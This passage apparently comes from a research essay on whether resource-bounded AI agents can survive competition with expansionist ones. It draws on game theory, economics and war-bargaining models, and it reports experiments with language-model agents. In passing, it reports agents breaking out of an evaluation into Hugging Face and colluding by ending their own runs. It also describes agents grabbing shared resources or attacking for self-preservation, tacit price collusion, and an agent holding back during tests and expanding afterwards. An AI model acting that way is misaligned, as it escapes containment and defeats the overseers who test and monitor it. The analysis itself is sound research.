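Foresight also lets agents agree on a limit before the contest begins. In 2025, Carlsmith argued that discussions of competition often confuse two problems. In a negative-sum contest, every party ends up worse off than under some available alternative, so all would gain by stopping. In other contests, a party's values give it an advantage, and that party may not want to stop.

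Two agents can both end up with more if they agree to avoid a negative-sum contest. In a simple example, each holds 100 units of computing power and they compete for 200 new units. They divide the new units in proportion to what each spends on the contest, and they lose whatever they spend. If each wants as many units as possible at the end, each will spend 50, get 100 new units and finish with 150. If they instead agreed to split the new units evenly without a fight, each would finish with 200. Both can calculate this beforehand, and neither wants the waste, so Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help such parties coordinate.

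Carlsmith's main example of waste is space colonisation, which Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled. Colonists send "seeds", or probes, to places with usable resources, such as stars. Each seed that survives the journey founds a colony, which grows and then launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed stars. If R is what a colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive, then

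successors per colony = R / (C · A)

Suppose each frontier colony leaves two successors while keeping pace with the frontier. Some colonies could pull ahead by launching sooner or aiming further away and accepting slightly fewer successors. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until no frontier colony can go faster without dying out, at which point each leaves one surviving successor on average, even if it launches a million seeds. Colonists use up their gains from growth to stay in front, which is why Hanson compares the process to a wildfire.

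Colonists at the frontier leave behind many resources that support only slow growth, because these are of little use to them. Hanson allows that a slower wave of colonists with different preferences might later use these resources, although he does not model this in detail. The leftovers could give bounded agents a place that they would not have to win from the fastest expansionists, though they might still have to defend it against slower ones.

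The model also explains why an agreement may have to come early. The first colonists need not care about speed, but after enough generations, selection leaves a frontier of colonists who mainly value whatever keeps them there. Even if all the parties would prefer to stop when a contest begins, selection can replace them with parties who would not. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era".

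Sandberg questions whether selection would have enough time to work. Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so they pass through many generations, but a civilisation could send probes directly to distant galaxies and need only a few generations. In Sandberg's earlier model, such a programme used limited resources, but he acknowledges that it was not designed for speed and that competition might change the strategy.

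AI agents fit Hanson's assumption about generations better than they fit Sandberg's, because developers can revise and copy them many times a year. They fit Hanson's assumption about property less well, because most servers already have owners and an agent that arrives first usually still has to pay rent.

### Rivals that value growth itself

An expansionist that wants to make paperclips would prefer not to waste resources it could use, so it has reason to accept a truce that saves them. Carlsmith contrasts it with "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. Locusts may have no reason to accept such a truce, since they want what others regard as waste.

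In the contest for 200 new units, suppose one agent, the locust, cares only about how many new units it gets, so it spends all 100 of its old ones. The other agent, which still wants as many units as possible at the end, does best by spending about 41. It gets 29 per cent of the new units and finishes with about 117, while the locust finishes with 141. The other agent could copy the locust and spend everything to get half the new units, but it would then finish with only 100.

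Carlsmith says that nobody can negotiate an end to this kind of contest with locusts. That is true if they value the burning itself, but a locust that cares only about new territory would accept some deals. If the other agent offered it three-quarters of the new units without a fight, the locust would get 150 of them instead of 141, and the other agent would finish with 150 units instead of 117. However, the locust would also keep its original 100 units, so it would enter the next contest with 250 units against the other agent's 150. The other agent should therefore make this deal if it looks only one contest ahead, but may have reason not to if it looks two ahead.

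Carlsmith concedes that he chose the most awkward opponent from all possible value systems, and that real competition may never produce it. But Hanson's frontier shows how selection could push ordinary colonists in that direction. Carlsmith's answer is to prevent locusts from arising or growing powerful, which would mean restricting competition from above.

Less extreme rivals can also have advantages that are hard to copy. Some come from a lack of moral constraints, as with Hendrycks's agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it. The most competitive strategy may also require suffering or tyranny, so an agent that opposes these would defeat its own purpose by using it. A cap on computing power similarly disadvantages a bounded agent, even if nobody considers the cap a moral matter.

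Bounded agents are also at a disadvantage when they have something fragile to protect. An agent responsible for people's welfare has to defend their food, water and air, while a rival with no interest in people may need to defend only its servers. If the one shop the accounting agent depends on closes, the agent can't finish its work, however much computing power it has, whereas an expansionist can abandon any single customer and grow elsewhere.

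Preventing value drift, the gradual change of goals over time, also takes resources. An agent that cares what its successors want has to check each copy and each update, while a rival that does not care can skip this work. Software makes part of it easy, because agents can compare copies bit by bit and correct errors. But such checks do not catch changes that come from learning or deliberate revision. The paperclip maker also has to do this work if it wants its successors to go on making paperclips. Skipping it mainly benefits locusts, which can accept any change of values that helps them grow.

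Agents that reflect less may move faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A bounded agent that paused its growth to reconsider its aims would fall behind its rivals. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, though Carlsmith does not say which.

None of these disadvantages is unique to good or bounded agents. An expansionist might have moral constraints or something fragile to protect, and a bounded agent might have neither. Some differences favour bounded agents. A hundred agents that each need 1 unit can all be satisfied with 100 units, so they have little to fight over and can reach agreements easily. Bounded agents also give others less reason to fear them.

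Markets could also favour bounded agents. A listener made much the same point about buyers as Cowen had, and Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Buyers who prefer bounded agents can therefore protect those agents only while they have enough money to do so. If expansionist agents held most of the money, competition would serve their preferences instead.

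### Whether defence is easier than attack

If a bounded agent can defend what it has with few resources, it can stop growing even among locusts. The debate about this has mostly concerned space, and Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence has the advantage there. They argue that whoever reaches a star first can use a small part of the star's resources for defence, while an attacker has to send a large force across many light-years. One of Carlsmith's critics put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20 per cent of the future's value. This was an informal judgement, and Carlsmith is much less sure.

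Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe, partly because their owner could destroy them rather than let an invader have them. The invader would then lose whatever it had spent on the attack. As he notes, this threat deters only invaders that want the resources. The threat would deter a locust that wants to grow, because the attack would leave it smaller, but not an agent that wants its rival gone.

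There are also physical reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, so a careful defender would have to do without them. If even a small group could set off a chain reaction that destroyed everything around it, local defences would not be enough. Someone would have to police every group that could start one.

The argument from distance does not apply to AI agents that share networks and data centres. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside an evaluation meant to contain them. Threatening to destroy its own resources is also a poor defence for the accounting agent, since deleting the shop's books would defeat its purpose. Its best protection may come from people who can disconnect an attacker or take the attacker's owner to court, whether or not the agent foresaw the attack.

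In the earlier example, protection took a hundredth of the rival's computing power. If it took a millionth, and the rival's computing power doubled every year, the accounting agent could ignore the rival for well over a decade. If attack were so easy that protection took as much computing power as the rival had, the agent would have to match the rival's growth every year, and attacking first might look less demanding than keeping up.

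## How foresight can make agents expand sooner

Guarding against a rival year after year can cost more than fighting it once. As an example, *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or dictatorship. He wondered whether his country might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment.

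An agent can have reason to act early even when defending its share takes few resources. If it expects to weaken, it could lose that share later, so it can gain by growing or attacking while it is still strong. Economists have studied this in firms that build capacity before rivals arrive, and political scientists have studied it in states that fight before a rival rises.

### Building capacity before a rival arrives

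Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that established firms can keep newcomers out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. Some of that capacity may stand idle until a newcomer appears, which raises costs. Capacity deters entry partly because the firm cannot undo the investment, whereas it could back out of a mere threat to expand.

Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined how an established firm's earlier decisions affect what a newcomer expects to happen if it enters. In his model, the firm cannot use threats it would have no reason to carry out once the newcomer has entered.

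In a hypothetical market, bookkeeping firms run their agents on servers that cost 30 a month each. The monthly revenue per server is 120 minus the total number of servers in use. A rival would also have to spend 410 a month on finding customers. If the existing firm and the rival can both cancel servers whenever they like, each will run 30 and earn 900 a month before the rival's extra cost. The rival enters because 900 is more than 410.

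Now suppose the established firm has leased 50 servers and must pay for them whether or not it uses them. It will therefore run all 50 even if the rival enters. The rival could then earn at most 400, by running 20 servers, so it stays out. The established firm earns 2,000 a month, only 25 less than it would with no threat of entry.

Leasing 60 servers would not strengthen the threat. If the rival entered, the firm would leave ten of them idle, because running them would lower its total revenue. Dixit's approach therefore gives a firm less reason to hold idle capacity than Spence's does. However, *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) found that a firm deterring entry can still have idle capacity when firms compete on price and need time to build.

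When demand is growing, the timing of an investment matters more than its size. *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015) models an established firm and a potential entrant that can each invest once. The threat of entry makes the established firm invest earlier, while the market is still small, so it adds less capacity than it would without the threat. This delays entry but does not prevent it. If both firms must invest a fixed amount, the entrant invests first, because new capacity would lower the price of what the established firm already sells.

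AI firms can often add servers in small amounts, which suits early expansion. But servers rented by the hour are a weak deterrent, because the firm can give them up as soon as a rival arrives. A long lease or a purpose-built data centre is harder to reverse. Cheap copying also limits how much profit capacity can protect. Schmalensee (1981) studied a version of Dixit's model in which the barrier to entry is the minimum size at which a firm is efficient. In that version, the monopoly profit a firm can protect is worth at most the cost of equipping the smallest efficient newcomer. That cost may be very low for a business that needs only a copied agent and a few servers.

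A bounded firm has less reason to keep rivals out. If it needs only 900 a month, it can let a rival in and still have enough. But the rival may keep expanding. In Bagwell and Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (1996), firms have fixed costs that they can avoid by leaving the market, so an entrant can commit to enough capacity to make the established firm leave. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to start with less capacity, which is the opposite of Spence's advice.

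### Fighting before a rival grows stronger

States face a similar problem, with no courts to enforce their agreements. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should be some peaceful division that both prefer to war. Rational leaders who understand each other's strength and aims may still fight if they cannot commit to that division.

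In a preemptive war, a state attacks to gain the advantage of striking first. Suppose two states divide 100 units, whoever strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time, and a war destroys 20 units and leaves the rest to the winner. Striking first is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 units on average, so each state will keep the peace only if it gets at least 56. Together they would need 112 units, more than the 100 available. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves, but he thinks they can make other disputes harder to settle.

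First strikes are easier to prevent when one side has limited wants. If a bounded agent needs only 30 units, striking first gives it a 70 per cent chance of having enough, which is worth 21 units to it. The expansionist still needs 56 units to refrain from striking. Any division that gives the bounded agent between 21 and 44 units therefore leaves neither side with a reason to strike first.

A preventive war arises from a change in strength over time. Fearon's argument has four steps:

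1. The declining side is still strong today, and winning a war would let it decide the division from then on.
2. Once its rival is stronger, the rival will demand more, and the declining side will do better to give in than to fight.
3. The rival would like to promise moderation now, but nothing will hold it to the promise later.
4. If even the best offer today cannot make up for the smaller shares to come, the declining side attacks.

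The declining side may have reason to start a war even if it does not expect to be attacked, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown, as Fearon puts it. The rising side may gain by limiting its own strength, since this can prevent such a war.

Fearon thinks preventive motives matter more in practice than first-strike advantages. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that prevention alone explains 1914, though he thinks fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war.

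Powell shows that the same mechanism explains coups and civil wars. Two sides divide a continuing flow of benefits and cannot commit to future shares. Either can use force to secure a lasting share, but force destroys part of the flow, and the balance of power is shifting. If both sides always want more and care enough about the future, they will fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the flow that fighting destroys. If d is one fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

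Parts of this argument apply to AI agents. "Fighting" could mean a cyberattack or a ruinous price war. The balance of power can also shift quickly, because a developer can give every copy of an agent a better model at once. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds. States have no court above them, but most AI agents have owners who can sue each other or switch an agent off, so the problem is more serious for agents beyond their owners' control. Defeating an agent may also be less permanent, since its owner can restore it from a backup.

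### An example with 100 units

In this invented example, a bounded agent and an expansionist divide 100 units of computing power each month. The bounded agent needs 30 units to do all its work. It does proportionately less with fewer and has no use for more. If they fought today, the bounded agent would win with probability 0.6. From next month, the expansionist will be stronger, and that probability will be only 0.2. The winner of a fight permanently gets all the remaining computing power, but the fight reduces the supply by 20 per cent, to 80 units a month.

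If the bounded agent fights next month, it will have a 20 per cent chance of having all 30 units it needs. That chance is worth the same to it as 6 guaranteed units (0.2 × 30), so the expansionist can offer it 6 units, keep 94 and expect it to accept.

Fighting today is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 units to the bounded agent, this month and every month afterwards. If it waits, it can get at most 30 useful units this month and then 6 a month. Over this month and n future months, the totals are

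fight now: 18 + 18n

wait: 30 + 6n

The totals are equal when n = 1, so the bounded agent gains by attacking now if it counts more than one future month. Over ten months, including the current one, attacking brings it 180 useful units on average, and waiting brings at most 84. Foresight causes the fight in this case, because an agent that looked only at the current month would accept the 30 units and keep the peace.

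The attack also carries a 40 per cent chance that the bounded agent loses everything. The expansionist averages only 32 units a month (0.4 × 80). Both would do better if the expansionist made a binding promise to leave the bounded agent 30 units a month. The bounded agent would get 30 instead of 18 and have no motive to attack, and the expansionist would keep 70.

The expansionist would have no reason to fight to escape this promise later, because a fight would bring it only 64 units (0.8 × 80). But if it could break the promise without a fight, it would cut the bounded agent to 6 units and keep 94. The bounded agent can foresee this too, so an unenforceable promise does not remove its motive to attack.

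Limited wants therefore do not prevent preemption when an agent's future share is insecure. They also weaken its bargaining position. A second expansionist with the same 20 per cent chance would value victory at 80 units, so it would accept no less than 16. The bounded agent would accept as little as 6 because it has no use for most of what it might win. It is also harder to compensate today, because all 100 of this month's units are worth 100 to a second expansionist but only 30 to the bounded agent.

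Even a binding promise might not cover the bounded agent's full need. Any secure share above 18 units is better for that agent than fighting today, so a hard-bargaining expansionist could offer 19 and keep 81.

The example also follows Fearon's model in letting the stronger side set the terms later. If the bounded agent could make the final offer instead, it could ask for as much as 36 units, because the expansionist would get 64 by fighting. The bounded agent would then have enough and no reason to attack. Letting the weaker side make the final offer would not secure peace between two expansionists. The weakening one could get at most 36 units a month later, but 48 by fighting today, so it would still attack if it cared enough about the future. Limited wants make a peaceful settlement easier to find, but the bounded agent benefits only if it has some say in the terms.

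### Changing the need, the cost and the speed

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. The last two columns show what the expansionist would have each month if it promised the bounded agent its full need, and what it would have if it fought later.

| Case | Bounded agent's later share | It attacks now if more than this many future months count | Expansionist's units with the promise | Expansionist's units from fighting later |
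|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 1 | 70 | 64 |
| Need is 10 units | 2 | 1 | 90 | 64 |
| Need is 50 units | 10 | 1 | 50 | 64 |
| Fight destroys 10 per cent | 6 | 1 | 70 | 72 |
| Fight destroys 85 per cent | 3 | 3.5 | 70 | 12 |
| Chance of winning falls only to 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 70 | 40 |

When the bounded agent needs less, the expansionist gives up less by keeping the promise. At a need of 50 units, keeping the full promise would leave the expansionist with less than it could win later, so it would have reason to fight to escape it. A smaller need does not make the bounded agent more patient, because the amount it can enjoy today also shrinks.

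The prospect of losing units in a fight deters the bounded agent surprisingly little, because a fight could destroy 70 per cent of them and still leave the winner with the 30 that the bounded agent needs. These losses matter more to the expansionist, which wants every unit. If a fight would destroy few units, the expansionist may prefer fighting later to keeping its promise. These results change if a fight could also destroy something the bounded agent cannot replace, such as the shop's books.

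A slower shift in power can prevent the fight. Suppose the two agents will deal with each other for ten months, and the bounded agent's chance of winning falls by 4 percentage points a month instead of 40 points at once. The expansionist can keep the peace by giving it 28.8 units in the first month and 2.4 fewer each month after that. These transfers add up to 180 units, the same amount the bounded agent would get on average by attacking immediately. But by the tenth month it gets only 7.2 units, about a quarter of its need, so it has lost most of its niche without a fight.

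Concessions can shift the balance between the agents, since computing power is both what they divide and a source of strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. He found that two sides can avoid war through a series of small concessions if each changes the odds of winning only slightly. A sudden jump in the odds can lead to war, though Powell argues that the jump has to be large if fighting destroys a substantial part of the benefits being divided. Handing over servers one at a time resembles a series of small concessions, while handing over the administrator's password could shift the balance all at once.

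### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have tested language-model agents in simulated wars, markets and struggles for resources. The war games come closest to the problem of acting before it is too late. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 21 games included resource competitions with deadlines and crises in which each side feared a first strike.

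Deadlines reversed the results. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only 33 per cent when there was one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

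This suggests that language models may act aggressively when they are about to lose their chance to act. But each model played only 12 games against the others, and a deadline differs from a gradual loss of strength. Because the models were free to ignore their own signals, the games also could not show whether a binding promise would have restrained them.

In resource experiments, agents have both grabbed early and held back. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) includes a log in which two Gemini 2.0 Flash agents share a battery with 15 units left. One has 13 units of power and aims to last another 11 turns. It notices the other agent in the room, decides to put its own survival first and takes 5 units. The other also takes 5, and by the next turn the battery is empty. The agents never tried to agree on a slower rate. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

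In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce or kill each other for it. The instructions gave them no goal. In one test, two neighbouring agents each had 20 units of energy, with no more to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. The two Claude models and three other OpenAI models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

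GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent when the researchers described the situation as a game. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had few trials. The agents were also short of energy from the start, so they were responding more to scarcity than to an expected loss of power when they attacked.

Another part of the experiment produced behavior closer to the difference between bounded and expansionist agents. In a world with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty and could not reproduce further, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. However, exploring does not necessarily mean acquiring more. Because the researchers had capped the population at 60, the experiment also does not show whether the settled agents would have stopped multiplying on their own.

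In simulated markets, the largest firms have shown restraint. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) ran three experiments, each lasting 300 periods, in which five GPT-4 agents chose how much their firms produced. It compared their output with the Nash equilibrium, at which no firm can gain by changing only its own output. In the last 50 periods, the four largest firms, which together held 95 per cent of the market, produced less than their equilibrium output, while the smallest produced more.

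The large firms thus left room for the small one, whereas Spence's established firms would have filled the market to keep rivals out. The paper attributes this restraint to tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Such collusion can give a small firm a place in the market, but customers pay higher prices. The agents could change their output every period, so the experiment did not test the irreversible investments that deterrence depends on.

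Results on price competition are similarly mixed. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language-model agents set high prices to get simpler pricing programs to raise theirs. When only language-model agents competed, prices ended up near the monopoly level in some set-ups and at the Nash equilibrium in others. Agents that received summaries of past prices and could see their rivals' prices seemed less able to keep prices high.

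Small changes in instructions can also affect how hard agents compete. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment to test whether seemingly harmless differences in wording between two prompts could substantially change market outcomes. Both prompts told agents to maximise long-run profit. One warned against undermining profitability, while the other mentioned aggressive pricing and said that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. An agent's readiness to expand early may therefore depend on its owner's phrasing as well as on what it foresees.

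## Commitments that other agents can check

Both agents in the 100-unit example would have gained if the expansionist had been unable to break a promise to leave the bounded agent 30 units. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party to a negotiation can gain by limiting its own choices, as long as the other side knows about the limit.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and a seller who knows this can hold out for a price just below that. But suppose the buyer makes a recorded $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she does best to accept it. The bet does not help him if she never hears of it or has already made a similar bet of her own.

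### Promises, reputations, preferences and programs

A promise alone doesn't change any agent's payoffs. In the 100-unit example, the expansionist would still gain 24 units a month by breaking its promise.

A breach can lose an agent more than those 24 units if other partners hear of it and withdraw enough business. This threat to its reputation works poorly against an agent that can start again under a new name, or one that expects to need no partners once it has grown, as a successful expansionist might.

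A fixed preference for keeping its word binds an agent even when breaking it would bring no later penalty. Some people return a lost wallet even when they are sure nobody saw them pick it up. Others can rely on such a preference if they know about it and expect it to last.

A verifiable program works as a commitment because it determines what the agent does and other agents can read it before the agent acts. If the code that allocates computing power cannot give the expansionist more than 70 units, the bounded agent can rely on that limit without knowing what the expansionist wants, as long as it knows that this is the code that will run.

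### Preferences as commitments

The earlier contest between two firms' sales agents is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 10 if both hold back and 6 if both expand. If only one expands, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2. An agent that cares only about earnings will always expand.

Suppose a developer builds a "reciprocal" agent that values mutual restraint as if it were worth 15 instead of 10. It prefers to hold back with a partner that holds back (15 against 14) and to expand against a partner that expands (6 against 2). If agents can see each other's preferences, two reciprocal agents can both hold back and earn 10 each. When a reciprocal agent meets one that cares only about earnings, it expects the other to expand and does the same, so both earn 6. The reciprocal agents end up earning more because their added preference for mutual restraint lets them hold back with each other.

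If preferences are hidden, an agent that cares only about earnings can pass as reciprocal and earn 14 from each partner, so agents of its type become more common. A reciprocal agent that cannot tell its partners apart will hold back only while at least 80 per cent of them hold back too. If fewer do, every agent expands and earns 6.

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, models the general problem. Individuals act on their preferences, and the preferences that earn higher actual payoffs spread. If partners can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give everyone a higher payoff if everyone used it. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in actual payoffs. In the sales example, a population in which everyone expands is therefore unstable when preferences are visible,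 and one in which everyone holds back is unstable when they are hidden.

The result depends on observability because partners can respond to an agent's preferences only if they can observe them. In a population where everyone expands, a few newcomers who recognise each other could expand against the residents but hold back among themselves. They would earn 6 in most meetings and 10 when they met each other, so they would spread. Without recognition, an agent that holds back gives up 4 and gets nothing in return. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that their results mostly hold when recognition is nearly perfect or nearly absent, as long as nobody randomises. The exception is that even a tiny chance of recognition can destabilise an inefficient outcome that would otherwise be stable, which favours cooperation.

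These results concern only the payoffs that make a preference spread. Two sales agents that hold back both earn more, so recognising each other can protect them. But the bounded agents in the seven-round example fell behind because they spent half their output on their purpose, and recognising each other would not have recovered any of that output. Chassang describes the same difficulty in his farming game, where sending beer to humans slows the growth of the whole group that sends it. He also notes that developers can choose how observable an AI's preferences are, whereas biology limits how well animals can observe each other's preferences.

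### Programs that read each other

Software can make recognition more exact. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call it CliqueBot. In the sales example, cooperating means holding back and defecting means expanding. If both firms submit CliqueBot, both earn 10. A firm that switches to any other program makes its rival expand, so it earns at most 6. The firms can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once and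 no court can enforce an agreement. Mutual expansion remains an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival always expands can do no better than expand.

CliqueBot is brittle because it compares programs' text instead of their behaviour. If one developer renames a variable or adds a comment, two programs that would otherwise act identically will fight. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that any rewrite that preserves behaviour defeats this kind of cooperation. Two companies that built their agents separately would have to agree on every character and install every update at the same time.

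A program can avoid this problem by looking for a proof of how the other program will behave. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues introduced DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof system proves only true statements, so no program can defect against DupocBot while DupocBot cooperates.

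Two copies of DupocBot seem to face a vicious circle, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves it:

1. Take the statement "both copies cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both searches will find that proof and both copies will cooperate, which makes the statement true.
2. The proof system can itself establish this link from "provable" to "true".
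3. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove such a link for a statement can also prove the statement.
4. If the length limit is large enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

A program's default action when it finds no proof also affects the outcome. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when CupodBot and DupocBot meet with the same length limit, DupocBot always defects and CupodBot always cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In the sales example, CupodBot would earn 2 and DupocBot 14. An agent that trusts others until it has proof against them can therefore lose to one that would have cooperated with a copy of itself.

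Proof-based programs are also hard to use. The search for a proof is finite but far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the programs' behavior without running them. The search may also fail to prove that a harmless program is harmless. For example, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot. Whether DupocBot can find a short enough proof that this program will cooperate depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

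Other programs simulate their opponents. If two programs always simulate each other, they never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed giving each program a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. With a 5 per cent chance at each step, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate. In the sales example, an opponent that always expands would earn 6.4 on average against this program, less than the 10 it could earn by cooperating.

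Programs that check their opponents can also spread. Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics from random starting mixtures of eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did. DupocBot usually survived alongside less careful programs, including one that cooperates with everybody. Once all the survivors cooperate, they all earn the same, so selection no longer favours the careful ones. If the careful ones then disappeared by chance, a single defector could take over.

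### Language models as readers

A language model can judge what a program will do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how accurate such readings are by giving models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

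In the sales example, cooperation could survive errors at this rate. Two agents that hold back whenever they judge their partner to be reciprocal, and that each judge wrongly 12 per cent of the time, would earn about 9.5 each on average. An agent that always expands would earn about 7 against such a partner. However, the test strategies came from a public library, and their programmers were not trying to fool a reader of the code. An expansionist that could pass as reciprocal more than 44 per cent of the time would earn more than the reciprocal agents.

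Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs that played against each other. All the agents used the model Kimi K2, but some were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs meant to mislead, but did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost a few points to the other two types.

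Each contest lasted ten rounds, and agents could rewrite their programs between rounds. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first round and relied more on the record of play, so the later rounds tested reputation more than verifiable commitment.

The type that spread depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an honest population and a deceptive one were each stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and lose points when an opponent takes coins of their colour, the agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types.

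Glass wrote nine short strategies in plain language instead of code. Claude Opus 4.6 applied each strategy to each of the others, reading both texts and deciding whether to split a sum of 60 equally with the other strategy or keep it all. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always kept everything came last because only the strategy that always shared gave it anything.

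Two features of the game made cooperation easier. The model applied each strategy as written, so no player could publish one document and act on another. Glass also assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, using the formula

value of v units = ln(1 + v)

Giving away half of the 60 units therefore lowers an agent's utility by ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, while receiving half raises it by ln 31, or about 3.43, which is about five times as much. An expansionist that values every unit equally would lose 30 by giving and gain 30 by receiving, so it would be no better off if everyone shared. A bounded agent that needs only 30 units would lose nothing by sharing.

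### What a partner would have to inspect

Real AI agents are harder to read than these strategies. An agent's conduct depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its prompt, its memory and the tools it can use. Even if the accounting agent's owner published its weights and a partner checked them, a one-line instruction to win more customers could still make it expand. If the owner published the prompt as well, a file of saved instructions could have the same effect. Even a partner that had access to everything could not read billions of weights as it would read a short program.

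The partner could test the agent instead, but Duclaux and colleagues show when such observation fails. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, then, leaving aside randomised choices, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game without observation. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. The same problem arises whenever an agent can tell a test from a real occasion, because it can hold back in the test and expand afterwards.

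Imperfect information about an opponent can still increase cooperation. In another set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only a probability estimate of which opponent they faced. Cooperation increased as the estimates became more informative, except in some narrow ranges where the estimates provided little information.

An owner can also alter an agent after the inspection. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would reveal a change, but someone still has to check that the computer runs the inspected file. In Chassang's simulation, agents revise their constitutions between rounds, so partners have to reread them before each trade.

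Even an unaltered agent can escape its commitment by delegating. An agent limited to ten copies of itself could pay another company to run an unlimited agent on its behalf. To prevent this, the commitment would have to cover every agent that the committed agent creates, funds or instructs, and each of those would need the same restriction. The owner could also retire the committed agent and start an uncommitted one. An agent with a bounded goal has little reason to delegate in this way, but that reassures a partner only if the partner already knows the goal is bounded.

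Better inspection would not always benefit people or bounded agents. Duclaux and colleagues study transparency partly because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other, and systems that can read each other may collude instead. Duclaux and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Two expansionists could also use readable programs to divide a market and shut bounded agents out.

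### Threats and the race to commit

A verifiable program can commit an agent to a threat as easily as to a promise. Suppose the accounting agent has the 30 units it needs, and an expansionist demands 5 of them, threatening to delete the shop's books if the agent refuses. If the expansionist can still back down, the accounting agent can ignore the threat, because the attack would use up 10 of the expansionist's units and gain it nothing. If the expansionist's code visibly makes the attack automatic, the accounting agent does better to hand over the 5 units. But the expansionist would have had no reason to make the threat if the accounting agent had already adopted a visible rule never to hand over units under threat, so each side has a reason to commit first.

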